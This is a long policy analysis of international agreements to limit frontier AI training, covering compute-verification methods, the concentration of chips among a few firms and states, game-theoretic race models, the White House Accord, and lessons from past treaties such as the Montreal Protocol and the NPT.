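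Negotiators on AI would similarly have to decide how small a secret training run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly and how reliably. Daley warns that better technology may not settle the argument. AI tools that help inspectors detect a violation could also help them infer secrets from harmless-looking records. A series of chip-use reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could keep the records and analyse them again years later with better AI. The inspected state might then offer less data, which would leave its rival with more doubt and lead it to ask for more access.

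Some methods would reveal less. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests that rivals could jointly build neutral data centres for sensitive tests. It also describes confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that could let one side test another's model without seeing how the model works. The brief cautions that this feature is probably not secure against every attack a state could attempt. Daley wants designers to measure what each method reveals and let the inspected state see what inspectors collected and kept. That would make some exposure easier to accept, but neither side could stop the other from combining the results with its own intelligence.

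### Methods of checking compute

Baker and colleagues separate two tasks. States must check that declared uses of compute follow the rules, and that nobody is using compute in secret. They describe six largely independent ways of gathering evidence, each of which might eventually be enough to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cover many of the same methods and put more weight on physical inspections, which states could start at once. The table draws on both:

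| Method | What it needs | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Access to data centres and a list of declared chips | Exposes sensitive sites | Ready |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Protection from reprisals | Depends on how many insiders know, and on their loyalty | Mostly ready |
| National intelligence | Informants, satellites, intercepted signals | Other states cannot easily confirm the findings | Ready |
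| Power meters and similar sensors | Tamper-proof devices and a reliable estimate of the power each task uses | Cannot directly show what a chip is computing | Basic meters ready, detailed analysis not |
| Taps on the links between chips | Devices and a small data centre that both sides trust | Strongest versions need new hardware | Early designs |
| Security features inside chips | Tamper-resistant designs without hidden back doors | Owners may have to replace older chips | Years of work for use between rivals |

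*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and reaches a similar conclusion. Physical inspection and power monitoring are usable now, while chips that measure their own use and methods of proving how a developer trained a model are still in research. States therefore choose between methods that work today but require extensive access, and methods that might protect more secrets but do not yet work reliably against a determined government.

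Estimates of the cost of the newer methods vary widely. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, some experts think states could have verification hardware ready for large-scale production within two years, for tens of millions of dollars. The most pessimistic consider it impossible. The board expects sophisticated on-chip methods would take a few years to develop and install on enough of the world's chips.

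One of the more promising intermediate methods limits how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. These chips could answer users' questions, because text contains little data, but could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code, so a company would reveal less about its work. The method would probably need only small changes to existing technology.

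Simple methods may also be enough for deterrence in some cases. Suppose each person who knows about a secret programme has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it within a year. If 40 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 33 per cent, just above what Gan's example requires with a 12-month window. If 200 people know, it is about 87 per cent. In practice, a government would choose loyal staff and threaten them with punishment, so the chances would be lower and not independent. Automation could also reduce the number of people who needed to know.

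Secret data centres are harder to deal with than declared ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips, in a way that rival states could both trust. But the design is only schematic, and the device would not detect chips that a state has not declared.

As improved methods let developers build dangerous systems with less compute, finding hidden chips would be the first verification method to become impossible, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Inspectors could still watch declared chips and track new ones from the factory, but this would cost more because more groups would be able to break the rules.

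Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites, but even a site with 1,000 could be too small for satellites to identify. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, 1,000 of them could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. One such run would not give a state a decisive lead, since developers have already trained larger models, but it shows how little time inspectors might have to find a violation.

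Gan's example holds the cost of monitoring constant during the pause. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous systems with fewer chips, inspectors would have to search for smaller sites, and deterring cheating would cost more. Support for the pause could then end before month 18.9. Cheaper sensors and shared inspections would lower that cost, and it is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

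Records of who owns the chips could narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Its separate survey of large data centres located only 15 per cent of the total, though it did not cover small ones. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the 4.5 million chips it has not traced to a specific owner to China, and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

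*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the United States and China can cooperate. Preparing for verification may take a long time. According to Daley, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system, and AI negotiators could not wait that long. If states began tracking new chips now, inspectors would later have to search only for chips hidden before tracking began. Each year without tracking adds to the number they might have to find.

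## How the concentration of compute in a few firms changes the incentive to join

When a few companies own most of the world's AI chips, negotiators have fewer governments to persuade and inspectors have fewer owners to deal with. But the governments that host those companies can block an agreement by staying out, and they would give up the most by joining.

### Where the chips are, who owns them and who can cut them off

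Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These figures describe where the chips are, but customers in other countries can use many of the largest systems through cloud services, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

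Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. All five are American, but they have data centres abroad. A treaty that applied to American companies only within the United States would therefore cover less of their compute than one that applied to them wherever they operate.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, Anthropic at least 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. These three and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta probably used less than half of the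 world's AI compute. An agreement that named only these five developers would leave the rest of that compute available to anyone who could afford to rent it.

Even fewer firms control the supply of new chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the figures below for design and fabrication. The lithography and memory figures come from *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, an anonymous online chart, so the memory share is only a rough guide.

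| Stage | Leading firm | Its position | Home government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | Over 60% of AI compute | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Almost every leading AI chip | Taiwan |
| Lithography (printing the finest circuits) | ASML | Only maker of the most advanced machines | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | About 57 to 62% | South Korea |

A government that stops exports at any of these stages reduces a rival's future supply but leaves the chips it already has. A cloud company can cut off a customer much faster, so the US government has more immediate power over a foreign developer that rents American chips than over one that owns them. Smuggling also weakens export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, although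 the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The buyer's government can also cut off supply. After the United States decided to allow exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Chinese customs officials initially blocked the chips, according to reports cited by TIME.

### Two states with a veto

In the earlier example with ten equal states, no state was indispensable when the agreement needed only nine. Now suppose one state holds 75 per cent of the world's compute, another holds 15 per cent and ten others hold 1 per cent each. These shares are close to Epoch AI's May 2025 figures for large clusters of AI chips, which put the United States at about three-quarters and China at 15 per cent. The agreement removes the danger only if it covers more than 85 per cent. (If exactly 85 per cent were enough, the largest state and all ten small ones could just manage without the second.)

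Every state gains 10 if the danger is removed, whether or not it has joined. Each large state loses 4 by joining, and each small state loses 1.

| State | Gain from joining if neither large state, or only the other one, is in | Gain from joining if every other state needed is in |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of compute | −4 if the 15% state is out | 6 |
| 15% of compute | −4 if the 75% state is out | 6 |
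| 1% of compute | −1 | −1 |

Both large states are pivotal because the agreement cannot succeed without either of them. Their decisions are therefore complements, meaning that each has more reason to join as it grows more confident that the other will. Each should join if it thinks the other is more than 40 per cent likely to. One of the ten equal states, by contrast, could have less reason to join as it grew more confident in the others, because the agreement might succeed without it.

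A small state's decision never affects the result. If either large state stays out, all ten small ones together cannot make up the difference, and if both join, they already cover 90 per cent. A small state that joins therefore loses 1 and gains no safety in return, though it might still join for access to chips or for good relations with a large state.

A minimum-participation clause should therefore count compute rather than states. If the treaty took effect once ten of the twelve states had ratified, the ten small states could bring it into force alone while 90 per cent of compute stayed outside. If it required more than 85 per cent of compute, either large state could ratify first without risking the 4 it stands to lose, because the treaty would not take effect until the other ratified too.

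The newest country figures change which states are pivotal. The United States and China together hold about 82 per cent, which falls short of the threshold. All countries except China together hold about 90 per cent, which exceeds it. On this count, China would have no veto, and a few middle-sized hosts would matter. But Poleg, using Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. On that measure, both are indispensable. Negotiators' choice of what to count would therefore determine which states could block the treaty.

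### When compute can move

The small states can stay outside the agreement without doing harm only while their share of compute stays small. Suppose both large states have joined, and some of their compute moves to small states that remain outside. When one of those small states later joins, it brings in its own 1 per cent, but the compute that had moved there moves again, to the states still outside.

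| Compute that moves (percentage points) | Covered by the two large states | Small states that must also join |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0 |
| 4 | 86% | 0 |
| 6 | 84% | 2 |
| 9 | 81% | 5 |
| 14 | 76% | 10 |

When 9 percentage points of compute can move, small states' decisions to join are complements until five have joined and substitutes after that. When 14 points can move, any small state can block the agreement by staying out. If nine joined, the tenth would host all 14 points plus its own 1, and the agreement would cover only 85 per cent of compute.

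If that tenth state joins, it gains 10 from safety and loses 1, for a net gain of 9. If it stays out, the agreement fails, but the state keeps 14 points of profitable data centres. It should therefore join only if hosting each point is worth less than 9/14, or about 0.64. A country that held almost no compute before the agreement could thus decide whether it succeeded, because everyone else had joined.

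Moving that much compute would be slow, because companies would need power, buildings and chips in the new location. But Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* already lists planned data centres outside the United States, China and Europe totalling almost 24 gigawatts, more than the 21 it projects for all of Europe in 2031. On the forecast's assumptions, these planned data centres would hold about 6 per cent of the world's compute, although developers may never finish some of them.

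The large states could limit this movement by applying their rules to their companies' operations abroad as well as at home. If Microsoft's data centre in a small state had to follow American rules, the company could not avoid them by moving there. Members that supplied the chips could also refuse to export them to non-members. American company law would not cover Chinese-owned or locally owned data centres, so limits on those would have to rely more on export controls. How much small states matter depends partly on how widely the two largest members apply their rules.

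### Fewer parties with more to lose

An agreement can be more likely to succeed when only two states are indispensable. If each is 90 per cent likely to ratify, independently of the other, the chance that both do is 81 per cent, compared with 74 per cent in the earlier example where nine of ten equal states had to ratify. But if either of the two large states refuses, getting more governments to sign cannot make up for its absence.

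Concentration also helps inspectors, because five companies' purchase records would account for most of the world's chips and very large data centres are hard to hide. The benefit may be uneven, because the largest sites are American. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If other Chinese sites are also small, the United States would have to search for more sites per unit of compute than China would, and might fear that it was getting the worse deal.

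Concentration also increases what the main host country would lose by agreeing to restraint. Epoch AI expects worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, equal to about 3 per cent of American GDP. Much of that spending is based on the expectation that demand for AI will keep growing. A halt to frontier training could lower investors' expected returns, although companies could still use the data centres to run existing models. A country with no such industry would lose almost nothing by signing the same treaty.

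So concentration makes an agreement easier to write and to check, but it also leaves the decision to the governments with the strongest economic reasons to refuse. Those reasons need not prevail, because a 3 per cent share of GDP is small compared with the losses in most accounts of an AI catastrophe. But companies feel the loss of revenue immediately and can lobby their government about it, while the benefit of a lower risk is spread over everyone.

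### How firms affect a government's decision

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, writing for ProMarket, describe AI regulation as a game that companies play alongside governments. A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, and the government can tolerate the evasion or enforce its rules more strictly. If compliance costs too much, companies can leave the market. Google and Meta left China rather than accept its censorship laws, and Meta and Apple have delayed some AI products in Europe.

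When several countries regulate, companies can also play one off against another. Lancieri and colleagues cite the French developer Mistral's influence on EU rules and technology companies' capture of Ireland's privacy regulator. A treaty would remove some of these opportunities if every likely host country joined, but the same companies could lobby over its terms and ratification.

In the two-state example, lobbying can change a government's decision without changing its view of the danger. If pressure from companies raised the political cost of joining from 4 to 8, a large state would need to be 80 per cent confident that the other would join, instead of 40 per cent. The companies might press less hard, however, if the treaty also bound their foreign rivals. American laboratories could object to a domestic limit because Chinese laboratories would overtake them, and drop that objection once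 China had joined. China's joining would then improve American safety and also lower the American government's political cost of joining, which is another reason for the two decisions to be complements.

Firms may support regulation because common constraints ease the pressure to sacrifice safety, according to Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026). Large firms may also want rules that smaller ones find hard to meet or cannot see. In early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met US officials at the White House to clear up confusion about frontier AI rules. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the result. A government that negotiates mainly with the leading firms gets their expertise and cooperation, but may also bring their preferred terms to an international negotiation.

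### Why more laboratories can mean more danger

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that devotes more to speed is more likely to reach AGI first but has less left for preventing what the paper calls doom. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases total speed and makes doom more likely if AGI arrives.

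In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it stays in and hopes to win. Tan found the same behaviour in the race between two states.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety differs above and below the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few competitors, because firms spend some of them on safety. If treaty members cut every laboratory's compute but left it free to choose between speed and safety, a concentrated industry might therefore build AGI later and less safely. The paper's other remedies include reducing the number of firms, helping them commit to caution and setting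 up a cautious public project. A government with three laboratories could try any of these before reaching an agreement with another state.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race with illustrative numbers. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all. With *N* equally risky laboratories, each takes into account only 1/*N* of the danger it adds.

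If the industry acted as one, it would accept another month of delay whenever that lowered the accumulated hazard by at least *r*, the monthly discount rate. One of *N* laboratories acting alone accepts it only if the reduction is at least *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three laboratories, *r* at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, a laboratory requires a reduction of 8.3 per cent a month, compared with 0.25 per cent for the industry as a whole.

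The period in the table runs from AI that automates the engineering of machine learning to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field:

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common limit on all laboratories | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
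| Four or five racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |

Gan assumed the figures in the three-laboratory row, taking the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and fitting the strength of the contest so that laboratories would choose to spend half their compute on research. The common limit lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25 per cent to about 4 per cent. Gan gives each new laboratory its own compute, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed amount among more firms. Both find that danger rises with the number of competitors, at least in the cases Gan calculates.

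The number of laboratories also affects whether restraint by one encourages restraint by the others. In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows slightly, its rivals slow too if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each business is worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. The multiple is 0 for two laboratories, so when one slows, the other always does too. It rises to 3 for three laboratories and 15 for five. Restraint is therefore more likely to spread in a concentrated industry.

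Even so, one laboratory cannot reduce the risk much by slowing down alone. If one of the three slowed to the pace of the common limit, the other two would cut research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the common limit would bring.

### The White House Accord

The laboratories had a chance to coordinate without a treaty in September 2026, when several of their heads backed Dario Amodei's call to slow frontier development. On 29 September, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

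The one-page text calls for four layers of oversight at each company: controls on what its models can do, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. It specifies no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard. Trump had already rejected calls for a slowdown because he wants to keep America's lead over China.

The companies also promised very little in binding terms. A former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States notes in *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security News Wire) that the signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. They use "will" for a promise to meet regularly to set standards. The official adds that nothing in the accord changes the companies' commercial incentives to keep testing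 frontier capabilities.

Gan's model leads to the same conclusion about speed, because each laboratory gains as much from going faster as it did before. The audits might make laboratories put more effort into safety. If every laboratory raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, racing laboratories would also raise their capability research to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if the laboratories also followed a common limit on research. Gan's model omits any benefit from audits catching a dangerous AI model before its release, so it may understate their value.

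Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Their companies own much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic rent. An accord on audits can work without Microsoft and Amazon, but an accord on the pace of AI development would be easier to check if the companies that rent out the chips reported how their customers used them.

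A private agreement on pace could also break competition law, since rivals would be agreeing to delay their products. Gan cites US Justice Department guidance that judges joint research and standard-setting case by case, which might allow safety standards. But Gan also cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. A government could remove that risk by setting the limit itself. Fudenberg and Koh show that two equally advanced firms can both pause without a regulator if they are not too far beyond the safety threshold. But in one version of their model, a race remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI, so each firm would still need some assurance that the other would not resume development.

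The accord changes little for other states. Joining a light agreement might become easier for the United States, because its companies would already be paying for audits. But the accord does not require the companies to publish the audit results, so Beijing could not use them to judge whether American laboratories were holding back. No Chinese company signed. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the administration has since created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with the stated aim of keeping the United States in the lead.

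### How long the concentration will last

China is unlikely to match American chip supply this decade. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their total computing power would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's (880,000 H100 equivalents against 23 million).

Memory is the main obstacle for now. Huawei has relied on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as China then produced, its output would reach only about 11 per cent. Later, chip quality becomes the larger problem, because export controls deny China the most advanced lithography machines and its own versions will probably not be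 ready until after 2030.

The gap depends partly on American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented, so Chinese developers would probably take the H200s if Beijing allowed it.

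Europe 2031 forecasts that China's share will rise from around 11 per cent now to about 15 per cent in 2031. Europe would have 5 per cent and all other countries outside the United States 11, leaving the United States with about 69. The balance among companies may change more. Nvidia faces growing competition from Google. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Google's chip partner, Broadcom, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. But both Nvidia and Google are American, so a shift from one to the other would not give another government a larger say.

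The use of AI compute could become more concentrated than its ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 per cent of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if they started at 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would use about 80 per cent within five years. Epoch AI doubts that spending can grow fast enough to sustain these rates for long. If use became that concentrated, a limit on two companies would cover most of the world's AI work, and the American government would have even more to lose by imposing it.

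These shares can mislead because a dangerous system needs a certain amount of compute, whatever share of the world's total that is. By the end of 2025, companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, so a country with 1 per cent of them would have 200,000. If each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a month, 200 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The small states in the example could already break such a treaty if they had the engineers and used all their chips together.

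Better training methods will let more states carry out dangerous training runs. Suppose a dangerous system takes a month to train on 1 million H100s, and researchers cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year. After about a year and a half, a state with 200,000 H100s could train the system in the same time without buying more chips. The rate is invented, but there is evidence of large savings. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. That does not mean it took 90 times less compute to train, and a few benchmarks do not measure everything a larger model can do.

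Some developers also publish their models' parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that open-weight models such as DeepSeek's were not far behind the best closed ones, and the Asia Society put the best Chinese models two or three months behind the best American ones. Both estimates suggest that Chinese developers are not far behind the frontier despite China's much smaller supply of chips. A state needs far fewer chips to run a published model than the developer needed to train it.

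Openness could also slow a race. In Gan's model, laboratories that immediately published every capability finding would slow to the pace of the common limit, since none could get ahead. But real developers publish late and keep some research private, and their findings reach states outside any agreement. An agreement between the United States and China could control most large training runs as long as few other states can carry them out. As the compute needed falls, the agreement would depend on a growing number of small states that had no effect on its success at the start.

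## What earlier treaties show about joining decisions

Most models of AI agreements use invented payoffs, but governments have made thousands of real decisions about joining treaties, and the dates are on record. If states tend to join soon after others do, their decisions look like strategic complements, although states can also join at about the same time without influencing one another.

In 2001, France paid for a round of talks among about twenty mostly French-speaking countries, which produced 42 investment treaties. In *Competing for Capital*, Elkins, Guzman and Simmons (2006) doubt that many of these countries had much to gain, since investors from Burkina Faso were unlikely to put money into Chad. The signatures all came from the same talks, but someone who saw only their dates might think each had encouraged the next.

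### Influence, shared shocks and likeness

An invented example with five states shows how hard it is to tell the explanations apart. Each state joins a treaty as soon as membership is worth at least zero to it. At the start, membership is worth −2 to state A, −4 to B, −6 to C, −8 to D and −10 to E, and its value to each rises by 1 a year. If states influence one another, each state that joined in an earlier year also raises the value of membership by 1 (complements) or lowers it by 1 (substitutes). The table shows the year each state joins.

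| Version | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Complements | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Substitutes | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| No influence, but more similar states (−2 to −6 at the start) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| No influence, but membership is worth 5 more to everyone from year 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A group of states that influence one another can join a treaty in exactly the same years as a group whose members don't influence one another but are more alike. A shared shock, such as a scientific discovery or a cheaper technology, can make states join even faster.

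To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs something that changed one state's decision without directly affecting the others. Suppose a deadlocked parliament keeps A out until year 6. Each of the other four then joins a year later than it otherwise would if the decisions are complements, but no later if the states are merely alike. Such cases are rare, and events that delay one government often affect its neighbours too.

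### Two readings of the Montreal Protocol

*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) models governments that decide in every period whether to join a treaty whose net benefit to members grows over time. Spillovers between members and non-members can make one government's joining either increase or reduce the others' incentive to join. The treaty forms faster in the first case, where the decisions are complements, and more slowly in the second, where they are substitutes.

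Wagner works backwards from the dates on which countries ratified. In the five-state example, a researcher might estimate each state's starting value from its income and trade, then ask how much the states would have had to influence one another to produce the actual dates. If the starting values ran from −2 to −10, ratifications in years 2 to 6 would suggest that the decisions were complements. If they ran from −2 to −6, the same dates would suggest no influence. The result depends on how well the model predicts what each country would have done alone.

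The study estimates the direction and strength of this influence for the Montreal Protocol, Europe's preferential trade agreements and Germany's bilateral investment treaties. The title of an earlier talk by Wagner, *Strategic Complementarity in a Dynamic Game of Timing* (2011), suggests that each state's joining the Montreal Protocol increased other states' incentive to join, but not by how much.

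Researchers can also use such a model to run counterfactual experiments, removing one source of influence and recalculating when states would have joined. In the complements version of the example, removing the influence of other members would delay the last state's joining from year 6 to year 10. Wagner uses such experiments to explore why states influence one another. States might have followed others into the Montreal Protocol because of its trade restrictions, or because substitutes for the banned chemicals became cheaper as more countries bought them.

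Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, reached a different conclusion about the same treaty. They used a correlated probit, which estimates the probability that each country ratifies while allowing countries' choices to be related. They rejected free riding as a reason for not ratifying, which is evidence against countries' ratifications being substitutes. But they also found little evidence that countries followed their largest trading partners, and inferred that most acted without regard to what others did.

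Part of the disagreement may come from the data, since a record of whether a state joined contains less information than the date it joined. In the five-state example, two states have joined by the end of year 5 both with no influence and with substitutes, but the other three join at very different times in the two cases. By year 14, all five have joined in every version. A test based on the largest trading partners could also miss the influence that mattered. A country afraid of losing its supply of ozone-depleting chemicals would have watched the countries that made them, which were not necessarily its largest trading partners.

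Early members may also have promised only what they would have done anyway. Sandler and Murdoch's *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* found that countries' emission cuts in the late 1980s were consistent with each acting in its own interest. National income and two measures of national preferences explained most of the variation. But this line of work relied largely on estimated emissions, and the figures that countries reported to the UN do not show cuts rising steadily with income. If the finding is right, we can learn little from the early ratifications about how states would respond to one another when a treaty requires a real sacrifice.

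### Competition for investment

Investment treaties offer much more data. In a bilateral investment treaty, a government promises fair treatment to investors from another country and lets them take disputes to international arbitration. Elkins and colleagues followed about 6,800 pairs of countries from 1958 to the start of 2000, leaving out pairs in which both were rich. About 1,130 pairs signed a treaty. The researchers dated each treaty by its signature, reasoning that investors respond to signing, although a treaty usually binds a state only after ratification.

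A country that signs may attract investment that would otherwise have gone to a competitor, which gives the competitor more reason to sign. To test this, Elkins and colleagues calculated how many treaties a country's competitors had in force, on average, the year before, giving closer competitors more weight. They then estimated how this number affected the rate at which the country signed treaties of its own. They measured how closely countries competed in three ways:

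| Countries compete more closely if they have | Increase in signing rate for each extra treaty among competitors | Signing rate if competitors average 15 treaties, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| The same export markets | 5% | 2.1 times |
| The same export products | 11% | 4.8 times |
| Similar education and infrastructure | 4% | 1.8 times |

The last column compounds the estimated increase over 15 treaties. Few pairs signed in any one year, so even large differences in the signing rate took decades to add up. When competition is measured by export products, a country whose competitors averaged 15 treaties was almost 20 percentage points more likely to sign by the late 1990s than one whose competitors had none.

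Conditions that all countries faced also affected signing. Countries signed about a third as often during the Cold War as afterwards, and more often when there was more foreign investment worldwide to compete for. But competitors' treaties still had an effect after Elkins and colleagues allowed for these conditions. Treaties signed by countries with the same religion, language or former coloniser had no measurable effect. This suggests that a worldwide trend did not produce the result, since it would probably have made those treaties appear to matter too.

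It is harder to rule out that similar countries signed treaties because they faced the same pressures. Countries that export the same goods compete for investors, but a fall in the price of those goods would also hurt them all at once and might lead each to seek foreign investment. Using competitors' treaties from the previous year doesn't solve this problem if the slump lasts several years. Elkins and colleagues acknowledge that their method may slightly exaggerate how much countries influence one another, but they have separate evidence for competition. A country that exported only fuels, ores and metals signed at a rate about 27 per cent lower than one that exported none. Investors can build a shoe factory almost anywhere, but they can mine bauxite only where there are deposits, so mining countries had fewer competitors to worry about.

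When one government's signing of an investment treaty encouraged others to sign, the signatories were not necessarily better off. Caribbean governments agreed on guidelines to limit what they would concede to investors, but Jamaica then signed treaties with Britain, the United States and others that were inconsistent with the guidelines. Each government could gain an advantage by signing, but they might all have done better by holding out together. An AI agreement could spread in the same way if states that stayed out lost investment or access to chips, whether or not the agreement made anyone safer.

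States may also follow others because they learn from them. *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick 2025) finds that countries' climate actions are positively correlated over time, even though each country has an incentive to free ride on others' emissions cuts. In Melnick's model, one country's cuts give others information about whether a green transition will be worthwhile. Elkins and colleagues also found some evidence of learning, since countries signed more investment treaties in years when earlier signatories seemed to be attracting more investment. If a government with good information about AI accepted strict limits, others might similarly infer that AI was more dangerous, or restraint less burdensome, than they had thought. They would then become more willing to join even if the actual gain from joining had not changed.

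### Rivals and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. This means giving up something of much greater military value, so a government has reason to care far more about whether its rival has joined than about the total number of members.

By the end of the 1990s, Cuba, India, Israel and Pakistan were the only UN members outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan had stayed out as other states joined, but it had repeatedly offered to join if India did. The offer fits the idea that the two countries' decisions were complements, with each more likely to join if the other did. But Pakistan didn't have to act on the offer as long as India refused, so it is weak evidence of what Pakistan would have done if India had joined.

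In 1991, Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Each may have found it safer to join because the other was also forgoing nuclear weapons. But both had returned to civilian rule in the 1980s and wanted better relations with the United States, so these similarities could also explain why both joined. Egypt, by contrast, ratified the treaty in 1981 although Israel stayed out.

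Ratification dates can also mislead about whether states influenced one another. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg all ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 2 May 1975. They may have influenced one another, but the timing could also reflect their shared system of nuclear inspections, India's test of a nuclear device the year before, or the treaty's first review conference, which was about to open. A better test would compare what a state did after its rival joined with what it did after an unrelated state joined, much as Elkins and colleagues gave more weight to close competitors.

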